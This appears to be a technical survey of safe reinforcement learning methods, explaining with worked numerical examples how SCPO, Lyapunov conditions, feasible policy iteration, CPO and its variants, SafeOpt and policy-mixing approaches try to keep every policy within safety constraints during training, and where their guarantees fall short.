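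With two weights, training can get stuck at a bad point. Suppose the constraint says that the first weight must not exceed 1, and it is already at 1. The loss would fall if either weight increased, and the raw step is (0.1, 0.1). A method that used the constraint's slope would drop the first component and take (0, 0.1), which moves along the boundary. If the bank contains only the raw step, SCPO can change its length but not its direction. Every positive multiple breaks the constraint, so the projected step is zero. Because the weights haven't moved, a gradient computed from the same data gives the same raw step next time, and training stays stuck even though there is a safe way to improve.

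The policy can move again if the bank also contains another update, such as (−0.1, 0.1). An equal mixture of this update and the raw step gives (0, 0.1), the ideal step. With ℓ = 2, however, the ideal step fails the inequality, because the allowances for curvature bring the bound to +0.03. The constraint is a straight line in this case, but the algorithm doesn't use that information. A mixture of 0.3 of the raw step and 0.6 of the other update passes. It changes the weights by (−0.03, 0.09), so the policy moves slightly away from the limit while the second weight improves.

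Whether training escapes therefore depends on what the bank happens to contain. Random batches of data vary the raw step a little and may supply a useful direction. The acceptance test can't supply one, because it only accepts or rejects the candidates that the projection produces.

The earlier methods have stronger convergence results because they work with the full slope. Guo and colleagues prove that the objective converges to its minimum under assumptions that include convex objective and constraint functions, a known starting point strictly inside the limits, and a further condition on the slopes of the constraints where the sequence settles. Neural network training doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption. SCPO's descent result doesn't rule out stalling, because it would still hold if every step were zero from some update onwards.

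### Two small experiments

Cao and colleagues first try the method on a curve-fitting task. The network has one input and learns to reproduce sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(7x), while its output must stay between −1.4 and 1.4 for all inputs from −3 to 3. The target breaks this constraint at some inputs, reaching about 1.94 at x = 0.3, so a network that fits the data perfectly is unsafe. The backup is the function that always outputs zero. Each round of training uses 64 fresh random inputs, and the algorithm checks the constraint at 64 evenly spaced points.

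The trained network follows the target where it is within the limits and levels off near 1.4 where it isn't, with no violations at the points checked. For comparison, Cao and colleagues train a network without the projection and add a penalty to the loss for exceeding the limit. This network still breaks the constraint, even though they give it the advantage of using the slope of the safety metric. They use only one penalty strength in this experiment, and a heavier penalty might have reduced the violations. The task makes the projection easy to see but doesn't require SCPO, because clipping the network's output at 1.4 would enforce the limit exactly.

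In the second experiment, the network learns to imitate what the paper calls a malicious expert, an aggressively tuned controller with random noise in its actions. The system is a double integrator with the same dynamics, time step and force limit as the car in the earlier examples. Its position and speed must both stay between −15 and 15. The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that applies force in proportion to the deviations in position and speed.

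The algorithm computes the safety metric on a grid of 50 × 50 states, using a Lyapunov condition to check that the policy still brings the system to rest. It does not check states between the grid points. Training also uses only trajectories that end in a region from which the backup can bring the system to its target.

Cao and colleagues plot an example after 16 rounds of training, in which the policy's path has moved towards the expert's without breaking a constraint. They also estimate the starting states from which each controller reaches the target within a fixed time. At the end of training, the learned policy still succeeds from the states where the backup does, while the expert fails from some of them. The projection evidently kept the policy from learning the harmful part of the expert's behavior.

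This is encouraging, but the system has only two state variables, its dynamics are linear and exactly known, and all the rollouts are simulated. "Improvement" here also means closer imitation of a bad expert, so the experiment tests whether the network still satisfies the constraint when training pushes against it, but gives little evidence of how much useful learning the projection permits. Neither task includes a comparison between SCPO and simply halving each update until it passes the acceptance test, which would have measured what the projection adds.

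## What must the constraint say for safe weights to give lasting safe behaviour?

The induction over updates preserves only what g measures. For each policy to stay safe as long as it runs, g has to express a condition such that, from any state where it holds, the policy leads to another state where it holds. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this requirement, that a check guarantees lasting safety only if every state that passes it offers an action leading to another state that passes. One sufficient check is that the present state satisfies the constraint and the next state lies in the largest region from which lasting safety is possible. Designers rarely know that region, so they have to use a smaller one, which SCPO takes from its backup controller.

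### The Lyapunov-margin condition

Cao and colleagues assume that the designer has a backup controller and a set Ω of states that satisfy the constraints, including the system's resting point xₑ. From any state in Ω, the backup takes only permitted actions and keeps the system in Ω. They also assume that the designer has a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. Each step under the backup reduces V by at least α(‖x − xₑ‖), the guaranteed fall, which is zero at the resting point and grows with the distance from it.

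A new policy π_θ then has to meet three conditions in every state x in Ω, for some fixed γ that is at least 0 and less than 1:

- The action π_θ(x) is permitted.
- The next state, f(x, π_θ(x)), is in Ω.
- V(f(x, π_θ(x))) − V(x) ≤ −(1 − γ) α(‖x − xₑ‖).

The last condition requires the new policy to achieve at least a fraction 1 − γ of the guaranteed fall, which is all of it when γ = 0 and a tenth of it when γ = 0.9.

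For example, suppose the state x is a single number that doubles at every step unless the controller acts, so xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ. The action uₖ can be at most 1 in size, and x must stay between −2 and 2. A backup controller applies u = −1.5x, capped at 0.5 in size. When x is between −1/3 and 1/3, the backup halves it at every step. Let Ω be this interval and V(x) = x², so that V falls by 0.75x² at each step under the backup.

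With γ = 0.8, a new policy must reduce V by at least 0.15x², so the next state is at most 0.922 times as far from zero as the current one. From x = 0.3, the backup applies −0.45 and reaches 0.15. The new policy can be much more aggressive or much gentler than the backup, applying anything from −0.877 to −0.323 and reaching a state between −0.277 and 0.277.

The second condition makes Ω an invariant set under the new policy. A system that starts in Ω therefore never violates a constraint or needs a forbidden action, even though each condition covers only one step.

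The third condition makes the system settle at the resting point xₑ. V can't fall below zero, so its total decrease over an infinite run is at most its starting value. The decrease at each step must therefore shrink towards zero, and since it is at least (1 − γ) α(‖x − xₑ‖), the distance from the resting point must too. V also never rises, and it is small only near the resting point, so a system that starts close stays close. Control theorists call these two properties together asymptotic stability.

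The stability proof requires γ to be less than 1. With γ = 1, V would only have to be non-increasing, and the example system could satisfy its constraints while jumping between 0.3 and −0.3 forever instead of settling.

### Joining the two inductions

Let g contain these conditions for every state in Ω, so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means they all hold. If the first policy is the backup and each update preserves g ≤ 0, then every policy in training satisfies the conditions. The induction over time steps then applies to each policy, so each keeps the system in Ω forever. Cao and colleagues state this result as a corollary of their projection method. The corollary requires the conditions to hold throughout Ω, but their algorithm checks safety only on a finite set of hand-picked scenarios.

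The result also covers updates in the middle of a run, because all the policies share the same Ω and the same V. When the weights change, the system is already in Ω, and the new policy keeps it there while V continues to decrease. If each policy had its own region, an update could leave the system in a state that the new policy can't handle. If each had its own Lyapunov function, switching between two stable policies could make the system unstable.

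In their control experiment, Cao and colleagues define V as the sum, over all future steps of running the backup, of the squared size of the state plus the squared size of the action. One step of the backup then reduces V by exactly that step's contribution to the sum. For a new policy, the third condition means that each action must lead to a state from which running the backup would give a smaller sum.

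### How the backup limits the new policy

SCPO can't extend its guarantee to states that the backup can't handle. In the example, the designer could enlarge Ω to almost 0.5. At 0.5, the backup needs its full effort of 0.5 to hold the state in place, and beyond that the state grows even at full effort. A policy that used the whole permitted action could hold the system anywhere up to 1, since 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. SCPO might learn such a policy, but its conditions don't cover states outside Ω.

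The third condition also rules out harmless behaviour inside Ω. Holding the example system at 0.3 takes a constant action of −0.3 and breaks no constraint, but the policy fails the test because V doesn't fall. Any detour that temporarily raises V fails too. Changing γ doesn't help, because every permitted value requires V to fall. A designer who cares only about the constraints could drop the third condition and keep the other two, which are enough for invariance.

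### A region that belongs to the current policy

The alternative is to replace Ω with the current policy's feasible region R and recompute R after every update. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) builds a complete training algorithm on this idea. Each round evaluates the current policy's long-term reward, identifies the policy's feasible region and then improves the policy.

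To identify the region, they use a feasibility function F, which is zero inside R and positive outside. One version is F(x) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to the γ in SCPO. F is zero if there is never a violation. If γ = 0.9, F is 0.729 when the violation is three steps away and about 0.35 when it is ten steps away. In a safe state, F is γ times its value in the next state, so an algorithm can compute it recursively, in the same way as a long-term reward.

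The improvement step follows different rules inside and outside R:

- Inside R, the new policy takes the action with the best long-term reward among those that keep the next state in R.
- Outside R, it ignores reward and takes the action that leads to the lowest value of F, which postpones the violation for as long as possible.

If the algorithm starts from the cautious backup in the example, R is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The new policy may hold the state at 0.3 if that earns a reward, because the state stays in R. Outside R, full force towards zero is always among the best choices. From 0.8, it takes the state to 0.6 and then to 0.2, inside R. A single update can extend the feasible region to the interval from −1 to 1. No policy can extend it further, because outside that interval the state moves further from zero even under full force.

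The region can't shrink if the algorithm computes F exactly, because the new policy never leaves R. Outside R, F can't rise either. Suppose the system uses the new policy for one step and the old policy from then on. The new policy picks the action that minimises F, so F is no higher than under the old policy alone. The same comparison applies at the next state, so using the new policy for a second step doesn't raise F, and neither does using it for any later step.

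A similar argument shows that the long-term reward never falls at any state inside R. Yang and colleagues also prove that the largest gap between F and its best possible value shrinks by at least a factor of γ with each update. Their proofs assume deterministic dynamics and a finite number of states and actions. The example has a continuous state, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

Preventing the region from shrinking does little to protect a robot that starts outside it, which is another reason to begin training from a backup controller.

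For larger problems, Yang and colleagues use neural networks to estimate F and treat a state as feasible when the estimate is below 0.1. This brings back the short-horizon problem of the braking car. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, F is below 0.1 for a state with a collision 230 steps away, so even a perfect estimate would class that state as feasible. Yang and colleagues note that the approximation is valid when avoiding violations for some finite number of steps is enough to avoid them forever.

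They tested this version on cruise control, lane keeping, a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. In training runs with three random seeds, the final policies had no violations from any starting state on a grid of feasible states. Each of the four comparison algorithms had violations on at least one task, and one failed every lane-keeping test. On harder robot navigation tasks, violations under feasible policy iteration were close to zero. Snapshots from training also show the regions growing, but a few snapshots can't establish that a learned region never shrank between them.

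### A budget for expected costs

Random disturbances can make it impossible to rule out every violation. For systems with such disturbances, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) developed an earlier form of the same idea in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They count a policy as safe if its expected total cost over a run is at most some limit C. The cost c(x) of a state x might be 1 if the state contains an obstacle and 0 otherwise.

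Their Lyapunov function L works like a budget for the rest of the run. It is never negative, it is zero once the run has ended, and its value at the starting state x₀ is at most C. The new policy must satisfy the following inequality in every state:

c(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x)

The cost of the present state plus the expected budget needed afterwards must therefore not exceed the present budget. Summing these inequalities over a run cancels the intermediate values of L, so the expected total cost from x₀ is at most L(x₀), and hence at most C.

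The algorithm calculates L from the current policy, for example by adding the same allowance for each remaining step to the policy's expected remaining cost. Suppose the current policy has an expected cost of 2, the limit is 5, and a run lasts 30 steps on average. The unused 3 units allow 0.1 per step, so in each state the new policy's actions may need up to 0.1 more budget than the current policy's. If the new policy has an expected cost of 4.4 and its runs also last 30 steps, the next allowance is only 0.02. The allowances can't build up over many updates, because the algorithm recalculates them from the fixed limit each time.

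If the limit is zero, this becomes the invariance condition again. L(x₀) must then be zero, and since neither c nor L can be negative, L must be zero in every state the policy can reach. The states with L = 0 form a set that the policy never leaves and in which it never incurs a cost.

With a limit above zero, the guarantee is much weaker than SCPO's. A policy with an expected cost of 5 may have a cost of zero in most runs and 100 in a few. Chow and colleagues also prove safety only from the starting state x₀, so an update may increase the expected cost from other states. Such a guarantee is reasonable for wear on a machine, but less so for collisions with people.

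They tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while limiting how often it crossed obstacles. With a known model and exact calculations, their policy iteration algorithm always produced a policy within the limit. With neural networks, training started from a random policy, but once it found a safe one, all later policies were safe. The theory supports this lasting safety only if the networks' approximation errors are small. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) adds that these algorithms don't extend easily to continuous actions, such as steering angles, because they are based on value functions.

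### Policies that alternate between safe and unsafe

Even with exact calculations, training can go wrong if the condition can hold at one step and fail at the next. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example with one decision. Failure, A, B and the goal are four states in a row. In state A, the policy chooses left, towards failure, or right, towards B. The system moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. From B, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to A with probability 0.7.

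Each move carries a penalty of 1, with a discount factor of 0.95, so training favours short runs, including those that end in failure. The safety constraint caps the probability of failure at 0.85. This limit is very lenient, but it makes the problem easy to see.

At each update, the algorithm calculates what would happen if the system took one action and then followed the current policy. Among the actions that meet the limit, it picks the one with the best objective value, which is always "left" if "left" meets the limit. The table gives the failure probabilities from state A.

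| Current policy | Left once, then current policy | Right once, then current policy | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left |
| Left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Right |

The policy that goes right is safe, with a failure probability of 0.59. Going left also appears safe, at 0.82, so the algorithm switches to it. But the policy that always goes left has a failure probability of 0.89, which is unsafe, so the algorithm switches back. It then estimates 0.82 for going left again, and keeps alternating between the two policies forever.

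The figure of 0.82 is correct for a system that goes left once and right from then on, but the new policy goes left every time it returns to A. After going left, the system has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 chance of returning, and its failure probability from there is 0.89 instead of 0.59, which accounts for the missing 0.06.

SCPO also checks one action of the new policy at a time, but it requires that action to lead to a state where the same conditions hold, so the new policy can act again at the next step. In the failure example, going left once uses up most of the permitted risk, but the rule allows the full 0.85 again when the system returns to A.

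The budget method of Chow and colleagues avoids this mistake. Suppose it counts failure as a cost of 1 on the move that causes it, and starts from the policy that goes right. Spreading the unused risk evenly over the expected steps gives a budget of 0.85 in A and about 0.67 in B. Going left from A would need a budget of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.90, which is more than the 0.85 available. The method would accept a policy that goes left at random up to about 60% of the time. At 60%, the true failure probability is about 0.80. Lee and colleagues can't use this compromise because they want a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, which is easier to explain.

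Their repair keeps an action available only if it has met the limit in every round so far. Going left passes in the first round and fails in the second, so the algorithm excludes it from then on and settles on going right. This ends the alternation, but only after the algorithm has adopted the unsafe policy once. If each policy controlled a real system, even that single use could cause a failure. Evaluating the complete candidate policy before adopting it, as SCPO's acceptance test does, would reveal its failure probability of 0.89.

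Remembering every verdict is also risky when the estimates contain errors. Reinforcement learning often starts with arbitrary estimates and improves them gradually. If the first estimate for going right happened to be 0.9, the algorithm would permanently exclude that safe action, even after the estimate improved.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose a second version that records whether each action meets the limit at each time horizon, instead of in each training round. It starts with the probability of failure within one step, which doesn't depend on what the policy does later, then moves to two steps, three steps and so on. An action must meet the limit at every horizon. In the example, the probability of failure after going left is 0.7 within one step, 0.847 within three and 0.878 within five, so the algorithm excludes that action at the five-step horizon without running an unsafe policy.

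To save computation, the algorithm reuses the values from the previous horizon. This typically overestimates the risk, so it may exclude some safe actions. In a larger grid world with a cliff, the ordinary method classified unsafe policies as safe for a wide range of limits around 0.8, while the horizon method produced policies that met the limit. The horizon method requires known transition probabilities, and Lee and colleagues leave extending it to unknown systems and neural networks for future work.

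## How can an update be judged before the new policy is run?

Lee and colleagues can calculate how a policy will behave because they know the system's transition probabilities. Most designers don't know these probabilities and need to draw conclusions about the next policy from rollouts of the current one. Running the candidate policy in a simulator avoids this problem, but there may be no simulator good enough, and testing on a real machine can cause an accident.

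Old rollouts contain some information about a new policy. If the policy samples its actions from probabilities set by the network, the old rollouts include many of the actions the new policy would take, but in different proportions. If the new policy is twice as likely to take an action in a given state, each recorded instance of that action in that state can count double.

An update is hard to judge in advance because different actions lead to different states, including states the old policy rarely visited. Multiplying the correction factors along a whole run would account for this in principle. But the factors compound over a long run, so a few unusual runs would dominate the estimate.

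### Constrained policy optimisation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proposed CPO, an early solution for neural networks. Like Chow and colleagues, they limit the expected total cost of a run. The constraint is J(π) ≤ C, where J(π) is the expected cost of policy π, with a cost k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for a discount factor γ below 1.

CPO uses the advantage, which is the change in expected cost if the system takes a given action once in a given state and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The exact difference in cost between two policies is the average advantage over the states and actions of the new policy, divided by 1 − γ. CPO replaces this formula with a surrogate that keeps the new policy's actions but uses the old policy's states, for which it has data.

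Suppose a delivery robot takes a side road in 1% of its runs and brakes too late in 1% of those, so it crashes in 0.01% of all runs. An update raises these figures to 2% and 25%. The surrogate counts each change as if the other hadn't happened. Taking the side road more often adds 0.01% to the original 0.01%, and braking late more often adds 0.24%, so the predicted crash rate is 0.26%. The actual rate is 2% × 25% = 0.5%, because the robot now brakes worse on a road that it also takes more often.

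CPO limits this error by keeping the two policies close. It measures their difference by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become less alike. The average divergence over the states that the old policy visits must not exceed a step size δ. With δ = 0.01, the robot's update would still pass, because its average divergence is about 0.0098. The update changes the robot's braking on the side road drastically, but the old policy takes that road so rarely that the average stays below δ.

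Achiam and colleagues prove the following limit on the cost after one update:

J(new) ≤ C + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The table shows the last term, the slack, for ε = 1 and a cost of at most 1 per step.

| Discount γ | Slack with δ = 0.01 | Largest possible total cost | δ needed for a slack of 1 |
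|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 5 | 0.00125 |
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 10 | 0.00006 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 | 0.000000005 |

With a discount of 0.99, the bound allows a violation of 1,400 when the total cost can't exceed 100, so it rules out nothing. Setting ε = 1 makes the bound somewhat too loose, because ε shrinks as the policies get closer. If the action probabilities shifted by no more than about 7% in any state, and no advantage exceeded 1 in absolute value, ε would be at most 0.14. The allowed violation would still be about 200. CPO also limits only the average shift across states, so the shift in a rare state could be much larger.

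The induction over updates fails here because it assumes J ≤ C before the update but establishes only J ≤ C plus the slack after it. The slack doesn't build up over successive updates, because CPO estimates the current policy's cost afresh each time and compares it with the fixed limit C. A tolerance measured from each previous policy would build up.

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update for which the induction holds. It adds the possible error to the constraint, so the current cost, plus the surrogate change, plus β times the square root of the KL divergence, must be at most C. If the current policy is safe, it satisfies this constraint itself, so there is always a solution. But β is about 14,000 in the 0.99 example. If the current policy has a margin of 5 and the surrogate predicts no change in cost, the KL divergence can be at most about 0.00000013, which is about 80,000 times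 smaller than 0.01. They drop this version in practice because its steps would be too small.

The practical algorithm makes further approximations by treating the surrogate as linear in the weights and estimating everything from a sample of rollouts. It then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. This check resembles an acceptance test, but it uses only data from the old policy. With a 0.3% limit on crashes, the delivery robot's update would pass.

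In experiments, CPO did much better than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots, including a four-legged one and a simple humanoid, to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower region, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO's average cost quickly settled close to the limit. A method that adjusted a penalty during training often overshot or overcorrected. With a fixed penalty, the results depended heavily on its size. On one task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

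For most of its tasks, "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) added a safety margin to the cost, using a learned estimate of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon. This margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors. The results support using CPO to hold average cost near a limit, but they provide little evidence about the worst policy in a training run or the worst run of a policy.

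### When no update satisfies the constraint

CPO's update problem can also have no solution. Suppose an approximation error has left the expected cost 3 above the limit, and no change within the trust region lowers the surrogate by more than 2. Every update in the region then breaks the constraint. This can't happen if the current policy is safe and the estimates are exact, but noisy estimates can make even a safe policy appear to exceed the limit.

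When no step within the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint, CPO drops the reward objective and takes the step in that region that lowers the cost fastest. This is a sensible repair, but the bound on the next policy's cost no longer applies, because its proof requires the update to satisfy the surrogate constraint.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update in two to handle cases where no step within the trust region satisfies the approximated constraint. PCPO first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring the constraint, and then moves to the nearest weights that satisfy a linear approximation of the constraint. The trust region doesn't restrict the second move, so a solution exists however large the violation, unless the estimated gradient of the cost is zero.

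PCPO's bounds have the same slack as CPO's when the update starts from a policy within the limit. When the starting policy violates the limit, the slack grows as if δ were larger. For example, if the violation adds 0.03 to a δ of 0.01, the slack doubles. Across four control tasks, PCPO averaged about 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward.

PCPO projects weight updates as SCPO does, but doesn't allow for curvature. In the earlier one-weight example, where the metric is −0.2 + Δ + Δ², the straight-line approximation allows a step of 0.2, which actually raises the metric to +0.04. PCPO might correct the violation at the next update, but by then it would have adopted an unsafe policy.

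Another variant, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), addresses the weakness of averages. It is named after an inequality that bounds the chance of an unusually high value using only the mean and the variance. For a policy with a mean cost of 5 and a variance of 25, the chance of a cost of 15 or more is at most 20%. If the policy instead has a cost of 100 in one run out of 20 and zero otherwise, the mean is still 5, but the variance is 475 and the bound rises to 83%. The true chance in this second case is 5%, so the inequality can be very cautious, but it distinguishes the two policies, which a limit on the mean would not.

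Like CPO's bounds, the paper's bounds on violation after an update contain the factor 1/(1 − γ)², so they loosen as the discount γ nears 1 unless the trust region shrinks to compensate. Both also leave out any error from estimating costs with a finite number of rollouts.

### Methods that can stop at any time

An anytime method aims to have a safe policy whenever training stops, so every update has to preserve safety. One way to judge an update before running the new policy is to estimate the slope of the expected cost from the current policy's rollouts. The network gives the probability of each recorded action through a formula, so software can compute how changing the weights would affect the probability of high-cost actions. This provides the slope that SCPO lacks, provided that the policy chooses its actions at random and the metric is an expected cost.

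The same quadratic bound then applies, with allowances for errors in the estimates. Suppose the measured margin in the one-weight example is 0.2, give or take 0.05, and the measured slope is 1, give or take 0.2. The cautious values are 0.15 and 1.2, so the largest step guaranteed to be safe solves −0.15 + 1.2Δ + Δ² = 0, which gives about 0.114, compared with 0.171 for exact estimates. The induction still holds if the error limits and the smoothness constant are valid. If the measured margin falls below 0.05, the data are not enough to confirm that even the current policy is safe, and more rollouts are needed before training can continue. Halving the error takes about four times as many rollouts.

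The theoretical guarantees can require enormous amounts of data. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, discuss their own earlier method, LB-SGD, which estimates slopes from rollouts and keeps every policy within an expected-cost constraint with high probability. The number of samples in its guarantee grows with the 22nd power of 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.9 alone multiplies that number by 10²². LB-SGD kept to the constraint throughout an experiment run on a laptop with that discount factor. The bound is evidently very loose, but the proof doesn't cover runs that stop at a practical number of samples.

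### Lowering risk instead of keeping to a limit

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use slopes differently. Their method, CCPO, tries to lower a measure of risk and raise the reward in the same update. As with the feasibility function in feasible policy iteration, a risk of zero from a given starting state means that no violation ever happens. Unlike that function, the risk also increases with the size of the violation. CCPO uses the average risk over the starting states.

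The direction that raises the reward may conflict with the direction that lowers the risk. In that case, CCPO removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. If the reward direction is (1, 0) and the risk-lowering direction is (−0.6, 0.8), these become (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). Their average, (0.32, 0.64), raises the reward and lowers the risk. So does every positive combination of the two corrected directions, and together these combinations form the cone in the title.

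The guarantee has two parts:

- When the directions conflict without being exactly opposite, one sufficiently small update raises the expected reward and lowers the average risk. This assumes that both directions are exact and that their smoothness constants are known well enough to choose the step size.
- Under a further condition on the slope of the risk, training brings the average risk within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value possible in the permitted region of weights. This takes a finite number of updates, and the risk then stays within the tolerance.

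Neither part guarantees that each intermediate policy is feasible. If training starts from an unsafe policy, the risk falls with each update until it is near its minimum, but the intermediate policies may still be unsafe. Policies may also become unsafe after a safe start. When the average risk is zero, it is at its minimum, so its slope is zero and CCPO follows the reward direction alone. The theorem then guarantees only that the risk stays within the tolerance, not that it stays at zero.

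A policy that is certain to fail can pass a check with a small tolerance, and this could happen with the threshold of 0.1 in feasible policy iteration. If every run violated the constraint at step 459, the average risk with a discount of 0.99 would be just under 0.01, ignoring the size of violations. The induction therefore shows that the average risk is nearly minimal, which is weaker than showing that the policy is safe.

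Training also uses estimated directions, which the proofs don't cover. Hao and colleagues tested CCPO on four simulated navigation tasks. The table gives the average share of episodes in the last tenth of training that had a violation.

| Task | CCPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.91% | 50.17% |
| CarGoal | 0.48% | 46.89% |
| DoggoGoal | 0.30% | 4.79% |
| RacecarGoal | 4.49% | 26.12% |

The improvement is large, but CPO limits expected cost rather than the number of episodes with a violation, so the two methods' goals differ slightly. On two of the tasks, almost one episode in 20 still contained a violation. On a simpler braking task, both methods stopped the car in time from all 15 starting states, but CPO's policy was on average 39% more costly than the best possible policy, while CCPO's was only about 1% more costly.

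### Trying only what is believed safe

SafeOpt, published in 2015, starts from a few controller settings known to be safe and enlarges this set as it tests more of them. Suppose a controller's only setting is its gain. At a gain of 1, the safety margin is 0.4, and the designer knows that the margin can't fall by more than 1 per unit of gain. Every gain from 1 to 1.4 is therefore safe to try. If a trial at 1.4 finds a margin of 0.3, the set extends to 1.7. SafeOpt uses a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to estimate a range for the margin at each untested setting, and tries only settings that would be safe even if the margin were at the low end of that range.

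The induction is over sets of settings. If every setting in the current set is safe, the next trial is safe, and its result justifies a larger safe set. This induction step holds only if the assumed constant is right. If the margin can fall by 2 per unit of gain, the gain of 1.4 may have a margin of −0.4, and the first trial there may cause an accident.

This is why critics of safe Bayesian optimisation focus so much on constants. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* objects that SafeOpt's guarantee depends on a norm bound that engineers have no practical way to verify.

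Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that without some assumption about the unknown system, nobody can certify any policy as safe before running it. That is true, but some assumptions are easier to justify than others. An engineer may be able to defend a limit on how quickly a car can lose grip. It is much harder to defend a number for the norm of a function in an abstract space, which the paper's method needs.

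### Mixing a new policy with a safe one

Ni and Kamgarpour start from a policy they know to be safe and gradually bring in a better one. In a simulator, they learn candidate policies for different versions of a task, along with one cautious policy that is safe in all of them. In the real system, they don't know which version they face. At the start of each run, the algorithm randomly picks either the cautious policy or a candidate and uses it for the whole run. The weight α is the probability of picking the candidate.

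This makes the effect of α easy to predict, because the expected margin of the mixture is (1 − α) times the cautious policy's margin plus α times the candidate's. Suppose the score at each step is between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, so the total for a run is between −10 and 10, and its expected value must be at least zero. The cautious policy has a predicted margin of 2, and rollouts show that its true margin is at least 1. The candidate's margin could be as low as −10. The mixture is safe as long as (1 − α) − 10α ≥ 0, so the first update uses α = 1/11, or about 9%.

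The algorithm then runs this mixture and measures it. The predicted margin of the mixture is at least 1.82, and the rollouts confirm at least half of this, or 0.91. In the worst case consistent with the measurements, each further unit of weight costs 23 units of margin. The weight can therefore rise by 0.91/23 ≈ 0.04, to 13%. (These figures leave out small allowances for errors carried over from the simulator.)

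Each increase multiplies the odds of picking the candidate by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 10, and after 12 increases the candidate's weight is about 93%. If the measurements don't match the simulator's predictions for the mixture, the algorithm discards the candidate and starts another at a weight of zero.

The induction holds with high probability because the measurements of one safe mixture justify the next. But for a training run of a million episodes with a 1% allowance for statistical failure, the formula requires about 16,000 runs of the cautious policy before the first increase in the candidate's weight. If the mixture's margin halves as weight moves to the candidate, the next increase requires about four times as many runs.

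The main weakness is that only the average has to be safe, as in the method of Chow and colleagues. At a weight of 9%, about one run in 11 uses the untested candidate from beginning to end. If the candidate is terrible, all of those runs may violate the constraint, and the mixture still counts as safe because the other runs keep the average within the limit.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a 7 × 7 grid world where the agent sometimes moves in a random direction, and the amount of randomness varies from task to task. Their method and three others satisfied the constraint on ten test tasks, but theirs lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the other three. The cautious policy was easy to find here because a policy that is safe with the most randomness is also safe with less. In general, their proof has to assume that one policy is safe by some margin in every version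 of the task.

### Widening the set of safe policies

Vignola and colleagues learn a model of the system instead of measuring policies directly. A policy can then be judged safe before it is run if it meets the constraint under every model that is still plausible. Checking every plausible model is impractical, so the algorithm samples a finite number at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter constraint in each. After every episode, it uses the new data to correct the sampled models wherever they have become implausible. More policies pass as the models' predictions become more similar.

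Here, safety at one episode depends on at least one sampled model being close to the real system, and on the corrections never moving that model further away. With high probability, both conditions hold throughout training, so every policy that passes has an expected cost within the limit, whether or not the previous policy was safe. The proof assumes an initial policy that is safe under all the models plausible at the start. This policy continues to pass at every episode, so it is always available as a fallback.

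The number of models needed for the proof depends heavily on B, a bound on how far the real system can differ from the initial model. For a system with four state variables and a 5% allowance for failure, the formula requires 21 models for B = 1, about 8,900 for B = 2 and about 200 million for B = 3. Doubling B as a precaution may therefore make the method impossible to compute. These figures ignore how closely the best sampled model has to match the real system, which raises the number further. If a run lasts 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the initial policy has a margin of 5, one sampled model has to match the real system to within 0.000025 everywhere.

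Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of models can be large, but report that far fewer work in practice. In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, their method had no violations over five training runs per task. A version that checked only the average model had violations on both tasks. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a pile of tyres, using a small collection of neural networks as the models. The car stayed within its limit on collision damage while its driving improved. This experiment shows that the idea is workable, but it does not confirm the guarantee, because the proof covers Gaussian processes and not neural networks.

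### Why there has to be a path

Methods that never knowingly run an unsafe policy can fail to reach better safe ones. Suppose a controller is safe for gains from 0 to 3 and from 6 to 8, and the best gain is 7. Starting at 1, SafeOpt can extend its safe set towards 3, where the safety margin falls to zero. Going further would mean trying a gain that may be unsafe. SafeOpt therefore cannot establish that a gain of 7 is safe unless its statistical model supports a prediction across the whole gap.

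Vignola and colleagues' result includes this restriction. They prove that training ends with a policy nearly as good as the best one that a continuous path connects to an initial safe policy. Every policy on the path has to meet the constraint with some margin. Requiring a larger margin shrinks the set of acceptable policies and can disconnect two parts of it that were only narrowly joined.

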